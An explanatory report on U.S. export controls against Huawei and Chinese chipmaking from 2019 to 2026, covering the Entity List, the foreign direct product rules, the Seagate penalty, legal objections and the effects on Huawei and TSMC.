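# The U.S. export controls on Huawei and Chinese supercomputing, 2019–2021

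## The Entity List and Huawei's listing in May 2019

Between 2019 and 2021 the United States used its export control law against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone networks and smartphones, and against the companies that built China's fastest supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial and dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with American goods or technology without a government licence. A year later it extended the licence requirement to chips that factories abroad made for Huawei, which ended Huawei's supply from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's leading contract chipmaker. BIS also added the supercomputer builders Sugon, in 2019,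 and Phytium, in 2021. In October 2022 it used many of the same legal methods to control chips for artificial intelligence.

The 2019 listing was less drastic than it sounded. Huawei went on buying its most important chips for another year because American export law did not cover those sales.

### What the regulations reach

BIS works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly govern the movement of items. It has authority over an item only if the item is "subject to the EAR", which can happen in three ways. First, the item may be in the United States or come from there, in which case BIS keeps its authority wherever the item goes. An American-made server in a Rotterdam warehouse, for example, is still subject to the EAR. Second, under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item is covered if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content. Third, under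 the foreign direct product rule, an item with no American content is covered if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of equipment derived from it.

The de minimis threshold in section 734.4 of the EAR is 25 percent of the item's value for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for Iran and a few other embargoed countries. Only "controlled" content counts toward the threshold, meaning American parts or software that would themselves need a licence for the destination country.

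Suppose a firm in Taiwan sells a chip package to a buyer in China for $100. The package contains an American processor worth $15, which would need a licence for China, and American memory worth $20, which would not. The controlled share is 15 percent, so the package is not subject to the EAR, even though more than a third of its value is American. If a redesign uses a $30 controlled processor and the price stays the same, the share rises to 30 percent and BIS has jurisdiction over the whole package. The original version would already have been subject to the EAR if it were going to Iran. The American machines that etched the silicon are not counted in either case, since no part of them ends up in the chip.

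### What an entry on the list does

The legal test for listing is low. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that listed Huawei, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), there must be "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific and articulable facts, that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to U.S. national security or foreign policy interests. Those acting on behalf of such a party also qualify. BIS does not need a court's approval before listing a party, and the law exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments.

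The End-User Review Committee decides on changes to the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or modify one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

Each Entity List entry sets a licence requirement and a licensing policy. Huawei's licence requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that exporters could otherwise send to China without a licence. Its licensing policy was a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it. BIS also withdrew the licence exceptions that exporters can normally use.

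A presumption of denial is severe, but it is not a full ban. Exporters "can always apply for a license", as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) put it when announcing a later rule, and officials can still approve one. An Entity List entry is also less restrictive than the Treasury's blocking sanctions, which freeze the target's property under U.S. jurisdiction and forbid Americans almost any dealing with it, including payments. After May 2019 an American company could still buy from Huawei, accept payment from it, and sell it things that were not subject to the EAR.

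### The case against Huawei

Effective 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its non-U.S. affiliates in 26 destinations, from Belgium to Vietnam, to the Entity List. Its stated ground was Huawei's alleged violations of U.S. sanctions on Iran. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn had obtained a 13-count indictment that accused Huawei, among other things, of causing goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without the required Treasury licence, and of conspiring to do so. BIS also said that Huawei and its affiliates had committed "deceptive and obstructive acts" to avoid detection. It listed the affiliates without accusing each of specific conduct, reasoning that their relationship with Huawei created the risk and that Huawei would use them to get around the restrictions if they were left off.

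The indictment led to a conviction more than seven years later, after the charges had changed. In July 2025, a judge let a broader 16-count indictment proceed (JURIST, *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei*, 2025). Prosecutors streamlined it the following April, and the judge moved the trial from June to September (Bishop, *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, the jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts. The convictions covered business in sanctioned countries, including Iran and North Korea, and false statements to banks and U.S. officials (Sisak and Neumeister, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, 2026). Jurors acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and Huawei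 plans to appeal.

*Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets* (Davis, 2026) reports that Huawei was convicted of conspiring to evade U.S. sanctions on Iran, the part of the verdict most relevant to the listing. The jury accepted the core of what BIS alleged in 2019, and it applied a far stricter standard than "reasonable cause". The acquittal on obstruction weakens the support for BIS's remark about obstructive acts.

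### The temporary general license

Four days after the listing took effect, BIS partly relaxed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) restored the old licensing rules for 90 days, from 20 May to 19 August, and for four activities only:

- keeping existing networks running, under contracts signed on or before 16 May
- servicing Huawei handsets already on the market by that date
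- telling Huawei about security flaws in its equipment
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised international bodies

Exporters had to write and keep a statement explaining how each shipment qualified for the exemption. None of the permitted transactions helped Huawei build new products. The exemption was for people who already owned Huawei equipment, including some in the rural United States, where one trade group estimated that as many as a quarter of carriers used it.

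BIS extended the licence repeatedly, and in March 2020 it asked the public whether to continue. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) summarises the 25 replies. Thirteen came from companies and trade associations, which all supported the licence, and many asked for longer terms or a permanent licence. The other twelve came from individuals or anonymous writers, who were highly critical of Huawei or of the licence and wanted the licence ended immediately. BIS agreed with business that short extensions were a burden, and removed the licence in August 2020. The permissions to support networks and handsets lapsed, but BIS made the provision on security flaws permanent. It had already dealt with standards work in a separate rule that June.

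### Security measure or bargaining chip

The timing of the listing raised suspicion that it was connected to trade talks with China. BIS announced it on 15 May 2019, five days after the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods as the talks faltered. On 29 June, after meeting Xi Jinping at the G20 summit in Osaka, President Trump told reporters that American companies could sell equipment to Huawei where it raised no great security problem, and that the larger Huawei question would wait until the end of the trade negotiations. His willingness to negotiate over Huawei seemed inconsistent with treating the company as a danger to national security. He had also intervened in 2018 for ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese competitor. After an appeal from Xi, he pressed the Commerce Department to settle with ZTE and lift an order that had nearly shut it down.

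The stated reason for the listing is also only loosely related to the measure, since a licence requirement on chips does little to prevent sanctions evasion through banks. BIS did not base the listing on American officials' public worry about Huawei, which was that Beijing could use its equipment to spy on or disrupt telephone networks.

Other evidence suggests that the listing was more than a bargaining chip. Prosecutors had announced their charges against Huawei in early 2019, months before the May tariff increase. The Federal Communications Commission, a regulator with no part in the trade talks, barred carriers from spending a federal subsidy fund on Huawei equipment in November 2019 and named the company a national security threat the following June. After Osaka, the Commerce Department offered licences for sales that posed no security threat, but it left Huawei on the list and kept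 the presumption of denial. The first trade agreement between Washington and Beijing, signed in January 2020, left the listing in place, and BIS tightened the controls that May. If the listing had been only a bargaining chip, Washington would probably have traded it away by then. Most likely, the security agencies wanted the listing for their own reasons, and the president was willing to negotiate over how strictly to apply it.

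### The subsidiaries that nobody had listed

Huawei's Entity List entry of May 2019 names research centres, device makers, a small-loan company and a training school in Shenzhen, and sales offices as far away as Jamaica and Madagascar. BIS had to name affiliates individually because, according to DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025), a listing extended only to foreign entities that were not "legally distinct" from the listed party, such as its branch offices. A separately incorporated subsidiary was free to buy until BIS named it, even if Huawei owned all of it. However, a supplier still committed a violation if it sold to the subsidiary knowing that the goods would go on to Huawei.

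In August 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added another 46 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, 19 under Huawei's own entry and 27 under separate entries, according to its summary of the rule. In August 2020 it added 38 more in 21 destinations, bringing the total to 153, including the parent company. Of those 38, 22 were units of Huawei Cloud, the cloud computing business, and 12 were OpenLabs, a chain of Huawei centres in cities such as Munich, Delhi and Dubai. The main Huawei Cloud company joined the list fifteen months after its parent. A corporate group that can register a new company in a week or two has an advantage over a committee that must identify the company, vote to list it and publish the listing.

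In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, which automatically extends the same restrictions to any company in which listed parties together own at least half. If one listed firm holds 30 percent of a supplier and another holds 25, the supplier is covered, even if BIS has never identified it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* notes that the change was meant to match the Treasury's long-standing 50 percent rule for sanctions. Exporters now had to investigate who owned their customers, work that had previously fallen to BIS, and the law firm calls these new duties "eye-popping".

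The affiliates rule lasted about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, after Trump and Xi had met in Busan. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspension as one half of an exchange with China. A year later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. Trade talks with China are a likely reason. On the day the extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced a further two-month suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) tied to the latest round of talks. The two governments now plainly bargain over the reach of the Entity List. For now the old standard applies, so a Huawei subsidiary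 is outside the list if BIS has not named it and it is legally distinct from those BIS has named.

### Why HiSilicon could still order from TSMC

Listing every Huawei affiliate would not have cut off the company's best source of chips. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, owns no factory for advanced chips. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, and in 2019 its most important foundry was TSMC. BIS named HiSilicon in the original May 2019 listing. From then on, anyone supplying it with an item subject to the EAR, including American chip-design software, needed a licence.

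The listing did not stop TSMC from selling finished processors to HiSilicon, because it restricted only items subject to the EAR and these processors ordinarily were not. TSMC made them in Taiwan, so they were neither in nor from the United States. They contained little or no American content, which kept them under the 25 percent threshold, and the American machines and software used to make them did not count toward it. The foreign direct product rule then covered only goods that were controlled for national security reasons and came from technology controlled on the same ground, and phone processors ordinarily fell outside it. TSMC said in May 2019 that it had checked its position and would keep shipping.

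American companies also found that they could still sell Huawei products that were not subject to the EAR. Micron, the Idaho memory-chip maker, stopped its shipments to Huawei after the listing but resumed some in June, having concluded that those products were not covered. A rival selling a comparable product from the United States had to apply for a licence and expect a refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security came to see this as a defect. In its August 2020 rule, the bureau described an "uneven playing field" between such sellers. It also described Huawei companies using a foundry's design rules, which were themselves produced with American technology, to make "indigenous chipsets previously not subject to the EAR". By then the bureau had begun to rewrite the foreign direct product rule so that those chips would need a licence.

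## The 2020 foreign direct product rule and how it applies

The foreign direct product rule that BIS rewrote in 2020 was a Cold War measure. The United States introduced it in 1959 and gave it its modern form in 1996, according to Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*. Its aim was to stop factories abroad from using sensitive American know-how to make sensitive goods for an adversary. BIS's guidance, *General Prohibition No. 3*, sets out three tests, and an ordinary foreign-made item came under the EAR only if it met all of them:

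- The American technology or software used to make it was of a kind that BIS released only against a written assurance from the recipient, which generally meant that it was under national security controls.
- The foreign-made item was itself under national security controls.
- The item was going to a country in certain groups, which included China.

The rule also covered the output of a foreign factory if technology of that kind was used to produce the factory or a major component of it. The other two tests still applied.

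The earlier foreign direct product rule did not cover HiSilicon's phone processors because they were not themselves under national security controls. Those controls covered what the law firm Wiley, in *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions; Aims to Close Loopholes*, called "a fairly small subset" of products, which did not include smartphones or mass-market chipsets. Ordinary network chips fell outside the rule for the same reason, however much American technology was used to make them.

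### The May 2020 version

In May 2020, BIS wrote a separate rule for Huawei and left the old tests in place for everyone else. The Federal Register published the new rule as *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Creates a Special "Direct Product" Rule for Huawei* (2020) quotes a statement by Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, that Huawei and HiSilicon had exploited the existing rules.

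The new prohibition applies to any company whose Entity List entry is marked with footnote 1. It does not name Huawei, but BIS added the footnote to the entries for Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. BIS can extend the rule to another company by adding the footnote to its entry.

Footnote 1 lists sixteen classification numbers for technology and software in electronics, computers and telecommunications. Half of them cover lightly controlled technology and software that exporters could ordinarily send to China without a licence. The rule therefore no longer required either the American input or the foreign-made item to be sensitive. It also replaced the test based on the destination country with one based on the customer.

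Paragraph (a) of the footnote covered items that Huawei itself produced or developed, if they were the direct product of the listed technology or software. BIS gave the example of a chip design that Huawei makes with electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits. The EAR define a direct product as the immediate product of a technology, and the immediate product of design software is a design, not a chip. On its wording, paragraph (a) therefore restricted the supply of such designs to Huawei companies but did not by itself stop a foundry from turning them into chips.

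Paragraph (b) did that. It covered an item made outside the United States if two conditions held:

- The plant, or a major component of the plant, was a direct product of the listed American technology or software.
- The item was a direct product of technology or software that Huawei had produced or developed, such as a HiSilicon chip design.

The design did not have to be subject to the EAR. A "major component" meant any equipment, wherever it was made, that was essential to making the item to Huawei's specifications, including testing equipment. An etching machine built in Japan from listed American technology counted, as did a tester that only checked finished chips. One such machine in a production line was enough to bring the chips it made for HiSilicon under the EAR.

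Both paragraphs applied only when the supplier had "knowledge" that the item was destined for a footnote 1 company. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a supplier such as a foundry wilfully avoids the facts, for example by deliberately not asking where its chips are going.

BIS also gave manufacturers a grace period. If a plant had started making a paragraph (b) item before 15 May, it could ship the item without a licence until 14 September, about 120 days later. A foundry could finish HiSilicon wafers already in production, but it needed a licence for new ones. For paragraph (a) items, only shipments already on the dock or in transit on 15 May could go ahead. One commenter asked BIS to extend the grace period to six months to match a realistic production cycle. BIS refused, saying it had worked with many producers to set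 the period and no other producer had asked for more.

### What BIS changed in August

The May version required the product to come from Huawei's own design or technology. A plant could therefore use the same machines to make chips designed by another company and supply them to Huawei without a licence. Some commenters pointed this out, and on 17 August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the requirement from both paragraphs. Paragraph (b) then applied to anything the plant made, "no matter from whose design".

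BIS also widened the connection to Huawei. The May version applied to items "destined to" a footnote 1 company. Under the August version, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that either of two things is true:

- The item will go into a part, component or piece of equipment that a footnote 1 company produces, buys or orders, or someone will use the item to produce or develop one.
- A footnote 1 company is a party to any transaction involving the item, for example as purchaser, intermediate consignee or end-user.

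A new note specified that wafers count as items whether finished or not, so a foundry could not avoid the rule by shipping half-processed wafers for completion elsewhere. The grace period for chips that only the August version covered applied only if production had started before 17 August and the chips shipped by 14 September.

The table below shows how the two versions apply to four sales, assuming that the chips are made outside the United States with equipment derived from listed American technology, contain too little American content to fall under the de minimis rule, and were not covered by the older rule.

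| Sale | May 2020 version | August 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes a HiSilicon-designed processor for Huawei | Licence required, presumption of denial | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| Another firm sells Huawei a standard chip of its own design | No licence required | Licence required, presumption of denial |
| A chipmaker sells a chip of its own design to a supplier that builds a component for Huawei | No licence required | Licence required if the chipmaker knows about the Huawei component |
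| A firm sells Huawei a chip of its own design that is useful only in 4G or older equipment | No licence required | Licence required, reviewed case by case |

Whether a sale to a component supplier needs a licence can depend on what the seller knows. Suppose a Japanese firm sells image sensors to a camera-module maker in Vietnam. If the sensor firm knows that the modules are for Huawei phones, it needs a licence, even though it never deals with Huawei. It does not need one if the module maker serves a dozen phone brands and nothing indicates that the sensors are for Huawei phones. The licence requirement also covers items that do not become part of the component, such as a foreign-made instrument that the module maker buys to develop the Huawei order.

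In August, BIS added a note to the footnote allowing case-by-case review for foreign-made items that can support telecom equipment and devices "at only below the 5G level". Because of the word "only", a chip that worked in both 4G and 5G equipment still faced a presumption of denial. The August changes gave HiSilicon-designed 4G chips, which had faced a presumption of denial since May, a better chance of a licence, but required a licence for other firms' 4G chips for the first time.

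### Older chips and other requests

BIS received eleven comments on the May version. The most consequential request came from an industry association that wanted an exemption for products that relied on technology several generations behind the state of the art and on the market since 2011 or earlier. It proposed a cut-off for analog and mixed-signal chips, such as the power amplifiers and switches in radio equipment, made on 28-, 65- and 130-nanometre processes. (A smaller number generally means a newer process with more densely packed circuits.) It argued that such chips were much less critical to security.

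BIS refused to add a technology threshold. It said that the government had considered one before issuing the May rule and had decided that it needed to review every transaction for national security or foreign policy concerns. BIS also wanted the same scope for foreign-made items as for American ones. The second reason is stronger, because the 2019 listing already required a licence for even the simplest American chip, and exempting a foreign-made 130-nanometre amplifier would have shifted Huawei's business to the foreign maker. But the refusal meant that BIS had to review sales of parts with little military or intelligence value. The 4G note gave some relief, but it depended on what a chip could be used for rather than how old its technology was, so an old-generation chip for a 5G base station did not benefit.

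Other commenters complained that they could not comply. Chip design often involves several companies, and one commenter asked BIS to exclude items that Huawei had not wholly or primarily developed. BIS instead applied the rule regardless of who designed the chip. Firms no longer had to identify the designer, but the rule covered far more chips. Another commenter asked how a company could investigate the supply and design chains of all its customers and suppliers. BIS referred the commenter to the definition of knowledge and to its existing "Know Your Customer" guidance.

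BIS gave its broadest answer when asked to define "essential" equipment. It said that equipment was essential if it was involved in any stage of production, which the EAR defines to include everything from product engineering through assembly and inspection to quality assurance. The answer loosely described the equipment as falling under the classification numbers in footnote 1, although those numbers cover only technology and software. BIS later applied the answer to equipment made from the listed technology in its case against Seagate.

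### The Seagate case

Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, kept selling to Huawei after the August rule took effect, while its only two competitors, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped. In September 2020 Seagate's chief financial officer said publicly that he saw no particular restriction on the sales and did not think the company needed a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* cites 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021, involving about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. BIS based the case on equipment in Seagate's factories, not on American parts in the drives. The equipment included a laser system that inspected disks for tiny pits, bumps and particles. The system was a direct product of listed American technology, and BIS treated it as a major component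 of the plant because inspection is a stage of production. BIS applied the same reasoning to machines that etched and deposited thin films for the drives' recording heads. Both the machines and the technology behind them were in lightly controlled categories. BIS said Seagate had misread the rule by considering only the last stage of its manufacturing process.

In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, the largest standalone administrative penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The penalty was more than twice the estimated net profit on the sales, according to *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023). Seagate also accepted several years of audits and a suspended order that could cut off its export privileges. The bureau's director of export enforcement warned that any company selling to a footnote 1 customer needed to evaluate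 "its entire manufacturing process".

Seagate had reason to doubt its position well before then. In January 2021 the supplier of its etching and deposition machines notified it that the new restrictions applied to those machines, but Seagate kept shipping drives to Huawei. It profited from being the only seller left, and its drive sales to Huawei rose from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020.

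BIS had done little to settle the question while the sales were going on. In June 2021 Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee asked it which products the rule covered. Their report that October said that BIS's failure to clarify the rule's scope and the lack of enforcement had encouraged companies to keep shipping. The staff thought that the drives were probably covered because of the chips inside them, a different theory from the one BIS eventually used.

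In an October 2022 securities filing, Seagate still maintained that the drives were not subject to the EAR, Export Compliance Daily reported. It admitted the conduct when it settled six months later, so no court has ruled on BIS's reading of "major component" in this case. The text nevertheless favours BIS, because the footnote expressly includes testing equipment and BIS had published its broad definition of "essential" before most of the shipments.

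### The objection that the rule reaches too far

Footnote 1 can require a Taiwanese company to obtain an American licence before it sells a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese customer. Under international law, a state needs a genuine connection to the people or conduct it regulates abroad. Voetelink describes the connection in foreign direct product rules as the thinnest imaginable, because the rules can cover goods that contain no American parts and never enter American territory. The use of American technology in production does not establish a genuine connection, because states may regulate their own nationals abroad but goods have no nationality in international law.

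European governments made this argument successfully in 1982. The Reagan administration had extended its export controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to American-owned foreign companies and to products made abroad from American technical data. The European Community protested that the measure had no accepted jurisdictional basis, and Reagan lifted the controls that November after negotiations with the allies. The United States had justified the controls on foreign policy grounds, which are not a recognised basis for regulating foreigners abroad.

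Under the protective principle, a state may regulate foreign conduct that threatens its security or other vital interests, such as espionage. Voetelink argues that the principle can justify the Huawei rule because Beijing might use hidden access in Huawei equipment to spy on American networks. He also warns that governments can abuse the principle by defining security too broadly, and says the United States should explain its decisions better, especially for goods made with minimally controlled technology.

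Spying is a good reason to keep Huawei equipment out of American networks, but it fits the rule only loosely, because footnote 1 also blocks chips for phones that Huawei sells in China. To justify that, the United States has to argue that Huawei's general technical strength is a danger, an argument much further from the usual examples of the protective principle.

The newest version of the objection, in Teter's *Out of Control* (2026), is that the rule has no limit based on the end product, so in theory it could bar the sale of a French robot vacuum cleaner to a listed company. If such goods were dangerous, Teter argues, BIS would have put them on its control list. She also finds the rule hard to square with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, under which unilateral controls should be limited to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. She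 mainly criticizes the later spread of such rules to hundreds of companies, and accepts that the original measure against Huawei may have been a good-faith response to a specific threat.

The argument about harmless goods is flawed because Entity List restrictions depend on who receives an item, and an ordinary component can help a dangerous customer. The statute also partly supports BIS because it expressly covers the conduct of foreign persons, but only for items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Teter argues that BIS cannot enlarge that jurisdiction by regulation.

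The best policy argument for the rule is that it ended the advantage the 2019 listing had given foreign sellers over American ones. But the rule also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American tools. Within days of the May version, ArentFox Schiff asked in *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* (2020) whether it would unintentionally harm American semiconductor engineering.

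Foreign governments have objected far less than they did in 1982, although Voetelink cautions against mistaking their silence for consent. Teter thinks a legal challenge would probably fail. No international court could realistically enforce a judgment against the United States, and American judges tend to defer to the government on national security. A foreign foundry that defied the rule would also risk losing access to the American machines that brought its chips under the rule.

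## What the rule did to HiSilicon and Huawei

The argument for cutting HiSilicon off from foreign foundries assumed that advanced chips could come only from factories that used American-derived tools, that those factories would obey an American rule, and that China could not soon replace them. Strong evidence supports the first assumption. Foreign foundries mostly obeyed, though one of them still made chips that reached Huawei. China has only partly replaced TSMC, and the chips it makes are less advanced and in short supply.

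### TSMC's halt

On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), an analyst asked whether the company could build an advanced factory without American content in the next five or ten years. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, replied that technical progress would be "extremely difficult" without the best available equipment, and that TSMC was not trying to build such a factory. He had some reason to please the U.S. government, since TSMC was seeking federal support for an Arizona factory it had announced on 15 May, the day BIS announced the rule. Still, no foundry is known to have mass-produced advanced chips without American tools since.

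TSMC complied at once. Its chief financial officer said on the same call that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and planned to ship it no wafers after 14 September, when the grace period ended. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) identified Huawei as TSMC's second-largest customer, so the unnamed "Customer B" in TSMC's accounts is almost certainly Huawei. Customer B's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 8 percent in 2018 to 14 percent in 2019, according to TSMC's *2019 Annual Report*.

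Huawei appears to have used the grace period to stockpile chips. Customer B spent NT$167 billion in 2020, up from NT$153 billion in 2019, according to TSMC's *2020 Annual Report*. If Customer B was Huawei, it spent 9 percent more in eight and a half months than in the whole of the previous year. These figures support the speculation about very large advance orders reported in AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*. Huawei had started stockpiling earlier, and its inventories grew by about 73 percent in 2019, to 167 billion yuan.

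Complying cost TSMC little. In July 2020 it still expected to grow by more than 20 percent that year, because other customers wanted the capacity that Huawei was giving up. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a foundry with idle production lines would have behaved. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, also stopped selling to Huawei that September. Not every company complied, as the Seagate case showed. Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of illicit sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Those sales were small compared with the roughly $5 billion that Customer B spent at TSMC in 2019.

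### What Huawei lost

The stockpile delayed the damage, so Huawei's revenue still grew in 2020 before falling sharply in 2021. The table gives figures from Huawei's annual reports, in billions of yuan. The consumer business sells phones, tablets, computers and watches.

| Year | Total revenue | Consumer business |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 349 |
| 2019 | 859 | 467 |
| 2020 | 891 | 483 |
| 2021 | 637 | 243 |
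| 2022 | 642 | 215 |
| 2023 | 704 | 252 |
| 2024 | 862 | 339 |

Huawei reported shipping more than 240 million smartphones in 2019. In 2021 it shipped about 35 million, according to the research firm Omdia. Part of the fall came from selling its budget brand, Honor, in November 2020, a sale Huawei blamed on a persistent shortage of phone parts. Excluding Honor, which had shipped about 70 million phones a year, Huawei's shipments fell from roughly 170 million to 35 million, or about 80 percent.

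Another possible cause is the May 2019 listing, which kept Google's apps off new Huawei phones and hurt sales abroad. The loss of those apps cannot explain the collapse in China, where phones do not come with them. Huawei led the Chinese market in 2020 but had dropped out of the top five by mid-2021. The timing and location of the collapse both suggest that the chip shortage caused it.

The rule also applied to Huawei's most advanced AI chips. HiSilicon had launched the Ascend 910, a processor for training AI models, in August 2019, and TSMC made it on a 7-nanometre process. Under footnote 1, TSMC had to stop making the Ascend along with the Kirin, HiSilicon's phone processor. Huawei lost its foundry for AI chips two years before the United States restricted such chips for China as a whole.

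### Sales under licence

BIS still licensed some sales to Huawei. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 113 licences worth $61.4 billion, according to documents that Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. It approved 69 percent of the applications it decided in that period, a high rate given the presumption of denial.

The dollar figure overstates the trade because it is the maximum that the licences allowed, and companies often ship much less than a licence permits. Licences normally last four years, so the maximum comes to about $15 billion a year, more than the $11 billion that Huawei said it had spent with American suppliers in 2018.

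Qualcomm, the American designer of phone chips, received a licence in November 2020 to sell Huawei 4G chips, and Intel was licensed to supply laptop processors. Huawei's 2021 flagship phone, the P50, used a Qualcomm processor limited to 4G while competitors were selling 5G phones. The licences kept Huawei in the phone business, but the 4G limit made its best phones less attractive. The licences also meant that Huawei's spending on phone processors went to Qualcomm instead of HiSilicon.

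In May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked Qualcomm's and Intel's licences after Republican lawmakers objected to a new Huawei laptop with an Intel processor. By early July it had revoked eight licences that year. The loss mattered less for phones by then because Huawei was using its own 5G chips again. For the same reason, Qualcomm had already told investors that it expected no further chip revenue from Huawei after that fiscal year.

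### TSMC's chips in Huawei's AI processors

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of this design and that they had probably gone to Huawei.

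The newer Ascend 910C joins two dies in one package, so the three million dies from TSMC would be enough for up to 1.5 million processors. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. At that rate, the TSMC dies equalled nearly two years of output. TechInsights opened samples of the 910C in 2025 and found TSMC dies in them too.

Whether TSMC broke the footnote 1 rule depends on whether it had "knowledge" that the dies were for Huawei. TSMC said that it was cooperating with the Commerce Department and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, which is accurate if only direct sales count. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

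Heim argued that TSMC should have stopped when it saw the design, because it was for an AI chip and the customer had its headquarters in China. His argument is strongest under the October 2022 controls, which require a licence to make sufficiently powerful AI chips for any Chinese customer, so TSMC's liability would depend largely on the chip's performance. The design is weaker evidence that TSMC knew about Huawei's involvement, since other Chinese companies also wanted AI chips.

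TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. In April 2025 sources told Reuters that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. A penalty of that size would require sales of at least $500 million, since the maximum was twice the value of the transactions. No penalty against TSMC is publicly known.

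### Making foundries prove that a chip is harmless

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by changing what a foundry has to establish. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains the problem with the earlier guidance, which told foundries to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could understate a chip's performance, and its contract might forbid the foundry to examine the design file. The customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful.

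The January 2025 rule therefore presumes that any logic chip made on a process of roughly 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip for data centres. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* points out, this matters because the worldwide licence requirement otherwise leaves out some chips that are not for data centres. A foundry could avoid the requirement in three ways:

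- BIS had approved the chip's designer, or the designer counted as "authorized" because it had its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no Chinese parent and agreed to provide information for BIS.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirmed the same thing.

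If a customer orders dies with 20 billion transistors each and plans to put two in a package, each die is under the limit, but the finished product has 40 billion transistors and is over it, so neither the foundry nor the packager can clear it. The foundry could no longer rely on not knowing that Huawei was involved, because it needed positive evidence about the designer or the finished chip.

Two weaknesses remained. A Chinese designer could still obtain advanced chips if the transistor count was low enough, and the approval system was slow to take full effect. To keep their status for another 180 days, authorized designers originally had to apply for approval by April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. In August, a member of the House of Representatives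 called on the government to enforce the due diligence rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

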